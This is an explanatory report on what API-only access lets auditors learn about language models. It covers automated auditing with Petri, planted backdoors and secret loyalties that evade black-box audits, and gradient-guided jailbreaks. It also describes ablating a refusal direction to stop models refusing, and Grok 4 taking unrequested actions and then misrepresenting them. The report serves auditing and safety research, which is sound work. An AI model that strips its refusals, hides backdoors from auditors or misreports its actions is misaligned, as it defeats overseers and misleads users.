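# Black-box and white-box analysis of language model behaviour: what API-only access rules out

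## What each kind of access lets an investigator see and change

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a company sets during training, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. Most users of the strongest models don't have the weights. They send text to the company through an application programming interface (API), and the company runs the model on its own machines and sends text back.

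An auditor may want to know whether a model behaves differently under test than in ordinary use, and a researcher may want to know why it declines one request and grants another much like it. What they can find out depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an investigator can also read and change the weights and every number the model computes between input and output. Much recent research on model behaviour works directly with those intermediate numbers, so investigators with only API access cannot repeat it on a closed model. Researchers disagree about whether such research reveals more than patient questioning does.

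### From prompt to reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. Suppose a user sends the question "How do I pick a lock?" The company's server joins the question to any standing instructions and cuts the whole into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and the layers then work on that list. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The activation that matters most here is the residual stream, a running list that each layer reads from and adds to. If x_k stands for the residual stream at one token after k layers, then

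x_(k+1) = x_k + f_k(x_k, earlier tokens),

where f_k is the contribution of the next layer. Because that contribution draws on earlier tokens as well, the list of numbers at the question mark comes to carry information about "pick" and "lock".

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final token into logits, one score for every token that could come next. The softmax function converts these logits z into probabilities, giving token i a probability of exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. If "Sure" has a logit of 2, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") has a logit of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability, then the probabilities of "Sure" and "I" are 73% and 27%. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

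The API user receives the sampled tokens as text. The activations, and usually the logits, stay on the company's machines, so a user who reads "Sure" does not learn that a refusal had a 27% chance. Running the same question a thousand times would usually estimate that figure to within about three percentage points, but it would not reveal the activations.

Even the company running a model rarely saves its activations, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists among the evidence that exists only briefly. A partial exception is a cache described in a November 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*. It keeps key/value tensors, which are intermediate results used in processing later tokens, in storage beside the processors for up to 24 hours. The cache makes repeat prompts cheaper for customers, but they never receive the tensors. The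 lack of saved activations is a small obstacle for someone who holds the weights. Activations are determined by the weights and the tokens, so that person can recompute them by running an old transcript through the model again. An outsider with the same transcript cannot do this without the weights.

An API gives access to a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that safety classifiers run alongside Claude Fable 5.2 and can decline a request. The response then carries a label with the category of refusal, and a developer who has opted in can have an older Claude model answer instead. An investigator who overlooked the label might mistake the classifier's decision for the model's. The label lets investigators tell the two apart, but it doesn't let them run the model with the classifier switched off.

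### Levels of access

The terms black-box and white-box come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI audits, along with the intermediate term grey-box, and added two more, de facto white-box and outside-the-box. Grey-box access is black-box access plus some internal information, such as token probabilities. De facto white-box access lets an investigator run any process on the model indirectly; the only restriction is that the weights cannot leave the company. ("Giving outside investigators deeper access" covers how a company might arrange this.) Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data, deployment details and the findings of the company's own tests. An investigator can have a great deal of this access without being able to prompt the model.

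The table below condenses one by Casper and colleagues showing which techniques each level of access allows. An "attack" is an input or internal change designed to make the model misbehave. A gradient is a list of numbers giving how much an output would change if each input or internal number changed slightly.

| Method | Black-box | Grey-box (token probabilities) | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box only |
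|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions; attacks written by hand, found by trial and error, or carried over from another model | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by gradients or made directly on activations | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Interpretability: study of the model's internal mechanisms | no | no | yes | yes | no |
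| Fine-tuning: further training on chosen examples | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Review of training data, methods and source code | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

The grey-box column lists interpretability as ruled out because it covers only one common form of grey-box access, in which the investigator sees token probabilities. Casper and colleagues also include "inner neuron activations" among the things a grey-box investigator might receive. A company that provided activations on request would therefore still be offering grey-box access, and investigators could use them for a good deal of interpretability research.

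The row for fine-tuning simplifies what companies have offered. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning through its API, so customers could have the company change a model's weights without seeing them. A company can thus let an investigator change a model without letting them read it, or the reverse. Token probabilities, for example, let an investigator read a little but change nothing.

Not all authors mean the same thing by "grey-box" either. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigations after an accident, a grey-box investigator is typically a firm that has deployed someone else's model. It has the logs, the standing instructions, the documents the model could search and the record of its actions, but cannot see the model's internals. In their running example, a financial adviser's AI assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The adviser can check whether somebody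 planted a false document, the company that made the model can test whether poisoned training data played a part, and an outside regulator sees only the harmful replies and must infer the cause. Under the definition of Casper and colleagues, the adviser would have black-box access to the model plus some outside-the-box access. From here on, grey-box always refers to information from inside the model.

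*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) states that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Investigators doing these assessments therefore have a low level of access, limited in practice to what the public API returns.

### What commercial APIs return in late 2026

API access to the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models lets an investigator see less than it used to. The clearest example is token probabilities, which developers call logprobs because APIs report their logarithms. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without them in September 2026, and *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to the models that followed in November, tells developers to remove the setting from their requests. The GPT-5 series already had restrictions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error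 message to expect from that series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." OpenAI's general API reference still lists the option, but that doesn't mean a given model supports it. Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API query Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the logprobs field empty.

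Both companies have also stopped letting users control how randomly the server picks each token. Earlier models accepted a temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each token is drawn. At a temperature near zero, the server picks the most likely token almost every time. Requests to GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 cannot include a temperature, so an investigator can no longer ask for the model's most probable reply and has to treat each answer as one sample from an unknown distribution.

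The restriction on reasoning matters more. Current models usually write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and that text is the closest thing to an explanation that a black-box investigator could hope to read. In 2025 Anthropic still returned it in full for one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while its Claude 4 models returned summaries. No setting now returns the full text in readable form. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on current models they have to request it. The API also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that customers can send it back with their next message and the model can continue from it. If a customer asks the model to set out its internal reasoning in the answer, the request may be refused under a separate category, "reasoning_extraction".

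OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, describes much the same arrangement, in which customers can get summaries and encrypted reasoning but not the raw text. They also get a count of the reasoning tokens, so an investigator can measure and compare how much the model reasoned on different questions without learning what it wrote.

If the model in the lock-picking example above produces two thousand tokens of hidden reasoning before "Sure" or "I can't", then the 27% that an investigator estimates from repeated runs is an average over many lines of reasoning. Some may lead to a refusal almost every time and others almost never. The investigator cannot sort the runs into these groups from the answers alone, and a summary of the reasoning provides only indirect evidence for doing so.

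Encrypting a model's reasoning also limits experiments. An investigator can test what a reply depends on by changing one thing earlier in the conversation and keeping the rest fixed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that prevents this when the part kept fixed includes reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2, if a customer edits an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed it, the API returns an error. The customer can drop the reasoning and continue, but then both the message and the reasoning have changed. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's main API also drops reasoning after such edits. Anthropic says its check is meant to prevent distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output, because people had used edited conversations to get the model to print its encrypted reasoning. There is no reason to doubt this motive, but the check applies to auditors too.

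Anthropic has also restricted prefilling. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue from there, which shows how the model behaves once it seems to have begun complying. Anthropic rejects prefilled requests on Claude Fable 5.2 and suggests putting instructions in the system prompt, the standing text at the head of a conversation, instead. Instructions are a weak substitute for studying this behaviour because the model can decline them, whereas a prefilled opening is already in place when it starts to write.

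OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. It closed the service in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 to fine-tuning in April 2025 and will retire it on January 14, 2027. Researchers who trained a version of GPT-4.1 to misbehave, in order to study it, stand to lose access to that version on that day.

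An investigator with only API access does not control which model answers, a limit that has little to do with internals. Companies retire old models on a schedule, and OpenAI regularly updates the model behind the name chat-latest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider unannounced updates by the provider the main obstacle to preserving black-box evidence, and they know of no established way for an outsider to verify which version produced a given reply. Someone who has downloaded the weights can rerun an experiment on the same model ten years later.

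Some companies publish weights, and anyone who downloads them has white-box access. OpenAI has released a family of open-weight models, gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers should handle the full reasoning text, which OpenAI withholds for its hosted models. Casper and colleagues observe that academic work on evaluating AI has historically kept to openly available models, and outsiders whose methods need activations usually have no other choice. Their results therefore concern a different model from the one most people use.

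### The operations that need activations

Most of the white-box methods in the following sections rest on a few lines of vector arithmetic. The starting point is two sets of texts that differ in one respect. Set A might hold requests that the model declines and set B requests that it grants, which is how researchers find a refusal direction; if A holds flattering replies and B plain ones, the same procedure gives a persona vector. The researcher runs every text through the model, records the activation at one chosen layer and token position, and averages within each set. The difference in means is

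r = mean(A) − mean(B).

This vector, r, points from the average activation of B to that of A. Dividing r by its length gives a vector of length one in the same direction, u = r/|r|.

Once the researcher has u, they can do three things with a new activation x. They can compute the score x·u (the sum of the products of matching entries), which measures how far x extends along u. In steering, they replace x with x + αu, where α is a number they choose, and run the remaining layers on the result. In ablation, they replace x with x − (x·u)u, which removes the component along u and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

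This example uses three entries, though real activations have thousands. Let the average for A be (2, 1, 0) and the average for B be (0, 1, 0). Then r = (2, 0, 0), which has length 2, so u = (1, 0, 0). A new activation x = (3, 1, 2) has a score of 3. The average of A scores 2 and the average of B scores 0, so x lies on A's side, somewhat beyond A's average. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 1, 2), and steering with α = −2 gives (1, 1, 2). Steering always changes the score by exactly α because u has length one. Ablation gives (0, 1, 2), which has a score of zero. The third entry of x differs from both averages, but neither steering nor ablation changes it because the third entry of u is zero.

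A high score shows that the activation resembles those of set A, but not that the model uses the resemblance. Steering and ablation can test whether it does. If the model stops refusing when the researcher ablates u, and starts refusing harmless requests when the researcher adds u, that is evidence that refusals depend on that direction.

Two weaknesses of that evidence follow from the formulas. First, the difference in means includes everything that separates the two sets on average. If the texts in A also happen to be longer, u will partly track length, and a careless researcher will mislabel it. Second, ablation sets the score to zero whether or not zero is an ordinary value. It is ordinary in the example above, because the average of B scores zero. If the averages had been (6, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 0), the difference and the direction would be the same, but ablation would move every activation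 to a score far from both groups. Any odd behaviour that followed might come from the unfamiliar activation and have little to do with the property under study.

None of these steps can be run through an API that only accepts and returns text. Computing the averages and the score requires reading activations, and steering and ablation require changing them partway through the model's computation. A black-box investigator can change the activations by writing "be more flattering" into the prompt, but cannot choose which direction they move in, or how many directions at once. Nor can the investigator measure the change afterwards, because the only evidence of it is the text of the reply.

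Four further tools come up repeatedly in research on model internals.

- A probe is a simple classifier, often no more than a weighted sum, that researchers train on labelled activations so that it can read one property, such as whether a statement is true, from new ones.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of a large stock, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name.
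- The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's last step to it, the one that produces logits, for a rough view of which next token the model favours at that depth.
- Gradient attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each input token or internal number contributed to a particular output.

White-box methods do not all require the same access. Recorded activations would be enough to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder, so a company could in principle support both without releasing any weights. The logit lens also requires the matrix that turns activations into logits. Gradient attribution requires a backward pass through the layers, so an investigator needs either the weights or a company willing to run it for them.

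## Testing a model through its API

An investigator who cannot read or change a model's activations can still run experiments by varying the prompt. They can send a question in two forms that differ in one respect and compare the replies. With enough care, this reliably shows how often a model behaves in a certain way and which features of a prompt make that behaviour more likely.

### From a suspicion to a rate

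Suppose an investigator suspects that a model flatters its users. To test this, they need to measure something narrower, such as how often the model praises a business plan with an obvious flaw when the user claims to have written it. The investigator prepares 200 flawed plans and writes two prompts for each, one in which the user says they wrote the plan and one in which they say they found it online. The second prompt is a control that helps distinguish a model that flatters authors from one that praises every plan.

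Two replies to the same prompt usually differ, so comparing one reply to each version of a prompt would prove little. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares batches of replies to measure how much each word of a prompt matters. The method replaces one word with a close neighbour in meaning, then samples one batch of replies to the original prompt and another to the altered one. A separate program turns each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, so that two wordings of the same medical advice count as nearly identical. The word matters if the two batches differ from each other by more than the original replies differ among themselves. In a request for legal advice, a large effect from changing the person's name would be a warning sign.

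Investigators also have to decide how to divide a fixed number of queries between new prompts and repeats. With m prompts and k replies to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

B/m + W/(mk),

where B measures how much the true rate varies from prompt to prompt, and W is the average variance of a single reply around its own prompt's rate. Repeats shrink only the second term. In the extreme case, half of all plans always draw praise and the other half never do. W is then zero, and a test with 10 plans has a standard error of 16 percentage points however many times the investigator repeats it. New prompts are usually the better purchase, unless the question is about one particular prompt.

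Investigators rarely want to read thousands of replies, so they usually have a second language model, the judge, score them against written criteria. Judges make mistakes, and investigators have to measure those too. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used a judge to classify whether conversations showed a political loyalty that they had planted in the model under test. They labelled 50 conversations by hand, and the judge's verdict matched theirs on 45. In the other five, the judge reported loyalty where they had found none, so its rates were slightly too high. In one set of 100 conversations it flagged 19, and they put the true number nearer 13.

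The last step is to compare the two rates of praise. Suppose the judge finds praise in 60 of the 200 replies to supposed authors (30%) and in 20 of the 200 control replies (10%). The standard error of a rate p estimated from n independent replies is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.2 percentage points for the first rate and 2.1 for the second. The difference of 20 points has a standard error of √(3.2² + 2.1²), or about 3.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 12 to 28 points. The investigator can conclude that a claim of authorship makes this model more flattering, at least about plans like these.

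### Automated auditors

A list of single questions will miss behaviour that takes a long conversation to develop. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), open-source software in which one language model tests another over many turns. A researcher starts it with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of the situation to explore. An auditor model then invents a user, drafts a system prompt and holds a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can offer the target simulated tools, such as an email account, and make up their outputs. If the target declines a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. At the end a judge model scores the transcript.

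Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people outside the company would find the tool's results credible. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version comes with more than 170 seeds, and a conversation can run to 30 turns. The judge can score each transcript on 38 dimensions and has to cite the messages that support each score. A full run takes a few hours.

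One of the first studies with Petri shows what an investigator can learn by changing a model's inputs. Anthropic placed models as agents inside fictional organizations, gave them routine tasks such as summarizing documents, and put evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report it on their own initiative. Anthropic then changed one element of the scenario at a time. Models tried to report wrongdoing less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, when the organization's leaders were not complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Some still tried when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that familiar story patterns may influence the models more than any consistent concern about harm does. The experiment is good evidence about which elements of the scenario matter, but the explanation about story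 patterns is a guess about what happens inside the models, and the transcripts alone cannot confirm it.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran all 181 seed scenarios on every target, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts per target. Each target therefore has 1,086 scores, but six of them share each seed, so they are far from independent. The number of seeds sets the precision, as the number of business plans did above. Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores are largely arbitrary, because they depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour. A deception score of 0.05 is useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but it does not mean that the model deceives one user in twenty.

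A model can score low for misconduct because it failed to notice the opportunity. To make its scenarios harder to recognize as tests (a problem discussed in "Detecting test awareness that a model does not mention"), Anthropic moved the opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Several models' scores for taking drastic action that nobody had requested then fell. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity.

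### Tools that need more than a chat API

Prefilling, user persona sampling and raw text completion also need no internal information, but they require unusual control over the text that the model receives, and customers of a commercial API often cannot use them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) classes all three as "black-box tools". In that study, an auditing agent used them in addition to ordinary chat to search for hidden behaviours in 56 specially trained models. "Finding hidden behaviours with and without access to internals" covers the results.

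Chat models are trained on text in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. Customers of a chat API write the content of the turns, and the company's server adds the markers. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes the inputs a customer can supply, which are a system prompt, a series of user and assistant messages, and definitions of tools whose results the customer sends back. These inputs are enough for nearly everything Petri's auditor does. An investigator can also write the model's earlier replies, for instance to see how the model continues after apparently agreeing to something.

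Prefilling extends this to the reply that the model is about to write, and it has ordinary uses as well as adversarial ones. An investigator who prefills "The best answer is (" to a multiple-choice question gets a letter straight away, with no long answer to interpret. Anthropic's ban on prefilling began before Claude Fable 5.2 and covers Claude 4.6 and later models, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. Petri leaves prefilling off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it, according to Meridian Labs. DeepSeek still offers it, as described in its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, and also lets customers prefill the model's reasoning.

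In user persona sampling, the investigator ends the input with the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes the user's next message. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. An ordinary chat API rules this out, because the server always has the model write the assistant's turn.

Raw text completion leaves out the markers. The model receives a bare passage, perhaps the opening of a made-up report about itself, and continues it. OpenAI once sold this service widely, but in July 2023 it labelled the service "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models for it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* later gave September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for three remaining completion models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002. None of these was on the list of upcoming retirements that OpenAI published in November.

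| Technique | Can a customer of an ordinary chat API use it? |
|---|---|
| Repeated questions with controls | yes |
| Multi-turn auditing with invented users and tool results | yes |
| Writing the model's earlier replies | yes |
| Prefilling the next reply | on some models; not on Claude 4.6 or later |
| User persona sampling | no |
| Raw text completion | no; it needs a separate completion service or the weights |

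When a report says that "black-box methods" uncovered a behaviour, readers should therefore check which methods were used. If the work depended on those in the last two rows, the investigator probably had the weights, and an outsider could not repeat the work on a closed model.

### What query-only tests do well

A behavioural test shows what a model does, so recognising a lie in a transcript requires no theory of what activations mean. In *Petri 2.0*, Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, and Anthropic read the transcripts to find out why. Grok 4 would take a step that nobody had requested and then misrepresent it when questioned. Anyone can check such a finding by reading the same conversations.

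Tests through an API also cover the deployed system, including filters that a study of the weights alone would miss. It makes no difference to a user whether the model or a separate classifier declines a request. But plain API tests don't fully match real use, because they leave out the system prompts and software that companies put around their models. Testers who have a model's real system prompt and surrounding software can include them by using Dish, Anthropic's add-on to Petri.

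Testing a model through its API costs little. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, 3,000 queries cost $165 if each uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning. The judge adds to the cost, but the total is still small compared with the test designer's salary.

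Anyone with an account can rerun a published set of prompts on the same model or a competitor's. Anthropic's first round of Petri tests covered 14 models over a public API, and no outsider could have made a white-box comparison of the closed ones. But a test can be repeated only while the model and its settings remain available. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models without reasoning, hoping to elicit more varied behaviour. Anthropic says customers cannot switch reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, so they cannot repeat that setup on them.

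### Rare triggers

Suppose that 3,000 queries turn up no failures. The formula for the standard error gives zero, which would mean certainty. The investigator can instead find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If every query fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001, so the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. Lamerton and Roger collected 30 replies for each combination of test, model and auditor's knowledge. If none of the 30 showed a failure, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

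A failure rate below 0.1% can still mean many failures, because so many people use these models. The table extends the calculation to rarer failures, at the $165 per 3,000 queries estimated above.

| True rate of failure | Chance of seeing it in 3,000 queries | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost of those queries | Expected failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 | $165 | 100,000 |
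| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 | $1,650 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 | $16,500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | $165,000 | 100 |

So a test of 3,000 queries will almost certainly miss a behaviour that one prompt in a million triggers, even though that behaviour will appear about 100 times in 100 million uses. A well-funded auditor could afford the number of queries in the last row of the table. But if the failures involve dangerous requests, the auditor may lose the account before finishing the test. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block customers who send too many such requests.

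These figures also apply only to prompts like those tested, and paying for more prompts of the same kind does not fix this. Let f(x) be the chance of failure on prompt x, q(x) the share of x among the test prompts, and d(x) its share in actual use. The test estimates the sum of q(x)f(x), but the failure rate in actual use is the sum of d(x)f(x). If a model fails only in Welsh and every test prompt is in English, q(x) is zero wherever f(x) is not, and even three million replies without a failure would provide no evidence about the failure in Welsh. The gap between the tested and experienced failure rates is widest when someone has deliberately chosen the trigger, because they can send it whenever they like and may see a failure rate close to 100%.

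Casper and colleagues argue that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The calculation above relies on the assumption that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, which is often reasonable for ordinary users' prompts but never for an adversary's.

Investigators are more likely to find failures if they search for them instead of sampling at random. People write prompts designed to cause failures, and programs mutate the promising ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to design an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. Many attacks of this kind look like gibberish, and a person writing prompts by hand would rarely find them.

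Searching works best when the investigator has some idea of what to look for. Lamerton and Roger made open models loyal to one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Their fixed query-only tests detected nothing until the auditors knew which politician the models favoured, and seldom succeeded even then. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone can add a backdoor to any model so that no feasible amount of querying would find any input on which the altered model differs from the original.

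### What an audit is for

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor, answered each one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

| Limit, according to Casper and colleagues | Reply by O'Neil |
|---|---|
| A system has too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors must guess which ones matter. | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. |
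| Auditors cannot study components, such as filters, separately. | True, but an audit decides whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is a job for whoever fixes it. |
| Results can mislead. They depend on the auditor's choice of inputs, and a system can pass simple tests for discrimination despite biased reasoning. | The reasoning does not matter as long as the system consistently passes, ideally on a whole battery of tests. |
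| Explanations that rely only on inputs and outputs are often wrong. | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. |
| Tests offer little help in fixing the problems they find. | True, but fixing is an engineer's job, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. |

O'Neil accepts three of the five limits but objects that they are irrelevant, because an audit must establish whether a system harms people, not why. She is largely right about systems that make decisions about people. If a hospital's software gives black patients less care than equally sick white patients, the records prove the harm. Access to the weights would add little, because the patients' claim does not depend on which part of the software is to blame.

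Her answer about coverage, though, relies on historical records, which an API does not provide. They come from the company that runs the system, sometimes because a regulator requires them, so they are closer to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. They would also help a lot with the sampling problem, because the logs of 100 million conversations should contain about 100 cases of a one-in-a-million failure, provided that somebody can recognize them. Before a model's release, however, no such logs exist. A commenter on O'Neil's post also worried that historical records may contain confounding factors, which an auditor could sort out only with some theory of what is going on.

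O'Neil's reply about misleading results doesn't address another warning from Casper and colleagues, that developers who know the tests can adjust a system's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw, so that it passes consistently. Her own audits are fairly safe from this, because nobody can change how a system treated last year's applicants. Tests that send prompts through an API are much more vulnerable to it, especially if the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

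Whether an auditor needs to examine components depends on how long the verdict has to hold. If a filter stops every dangerous reply today, an audit of present harm should pass the system. But someone may later find a way around the filter, or the company may sell the same model without it. Safety would then depend on how the model behaves alone, which an auditor can't test through an API that always applies the filter. Casper and colleagues have the better case on this kind of question, which is the kind governments ask about dangerous capabilities.

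They also have a point about explanations, because some audits are meant to establish why a model gave a particular reply. Casper and colleagues note that in the European Union and elsewhere, people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation. Telling them that explanations are nonsense would not satisfy that right. However, black-box methods can explain more than either side suggests. The whistleblowing experiment and the word-swapping method of Rauba and colleagues both identify features of the input that change the replies, though they don't show what the model does between input and reply.

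O'Neil's division of labour makes sense for repairs. A developer already has white-box access to its own model, so an outside auditor can hand over the failing prompts and leave the diagnosis to the developer. Checking the repair is harder. Casper and colleagues observe that the main repair black-box results allow is further training on the failing prompts, which may not fix the underlying cause. They also cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. To learn whether a repair can be undone as easily, the auditor would have to fine-tune the repaired model, and OpenAI is about to end fine-tuning for the customers who still have it.

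## Refusal directions

Refusal is useful for comparing the two kinds of access because anyone with an API account can easily recognize and count refusals in text, and researchers with open weights have looked closely for their source inside models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that refusal depended on one direction in the residual stream in 13 open chat models. Researchers still use the paper's method, but they have since disputed what the direction represents and whether there is only one.

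### How the 2024 study extracted the direction

The team started with a harmful and a harmless set of instructions. The harmful set came from published safety tests and included requests for phishing schemes and computer viruses. The harmless set came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". The team used 128 instructions from each set to compute candidate directions and held back another 32 from each to choose among them.

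The team read activations at the template tokens, the markers between the user's last word and the model's reply, because by then the model has processed the whole instruction and is about to answer. For each template token and layer, they computed the difference in mean activation between the harmful and harmless sets. Llama 3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

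The team needed a quick measure of refusal to choose among them. Chat models of that time opened most refusals with the same few words, so the team added up the probabilities the model gave those openers as the first token of its reply (for Llama 3, the word "I", as in "I cannot"). They then converted the total p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A value of 0 means the model is as likely to refuse as not, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7.

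"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests every candidate vector on held-out instructions and selects the one whose ablation most lowers the log-odds of refusal on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector must raise the average log-odds of refusal on harmless instructions above zero. Ablating it must leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. The vector must also come from the first 80% of the layers, because ablating one from the last few might only stop the model from writing the word "I".

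For Llama 3 8B, the selected vector came from layer 12, at the token that closes the user's turn. Ablating it brought the average log-odds of refusal on harmful instructions to −9.7, and adding it brought the average on harmless ones to 7.7. The vector for Llama 3 70B passed much more narrowly. Adding it brought the average on harmless instructions to only 0.13, equivalent to a refusal probability of about 53%.

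Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, objected that opening words are an unreliable sign of refusal, since a compliant answer can begin with "I" ("I can do that!") and a refusal can begin with something else ("Here's why I cannot help"). They chose the vector from activations alone, picking the candidate that made harmless instructions most resemble harmful ones when added, and harmful ones most resemble harmless ones when ablated. The vectors they chose steered models about as well as those from the original procedure, so the 2024 result doesn't seem to depend on stock phrases.

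### The two causal tests

Because the selection had already favoured vectors that change refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran their main tests on fresh instructions.

In one test they added the vector to a model's activations while it answered 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They added it at every token, but only at the layer it came from. The models rarely refused these instructions normally, but did refuse them when the vector was added. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

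In the other test, they ablated the direction at every layer and token while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but largely stopped refusing when the direction was ablated. The 13 models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their developers had used two different kinds of safety training, so the result was not specific to one company's method.

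The team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether it was harmful. A reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that it is round.

Ablation also had a small effect beyond refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the ablation on seven models, most of them newer, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 3 to 8 points. Many of the test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so the drop may come from the same tendency that produces refusals.

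Arditi and colleagues then used the direction to examine a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreak was a string of near-gibberish that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests when appended to them. On 128 harmful requests, the activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction, both with no string added and with a random string of the same length. With the jailbreak string added, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens) that normally contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. An API user could have discovered that the string worked but could not have found this explanation, which covers only one string and one small model.

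### Harmfulness and refusal

The harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused, so the difference in means between the two sets could track harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these possibilities by adding harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model went on to accept were closer to the other harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, the activations grouped by whether the model was about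 to refuse.

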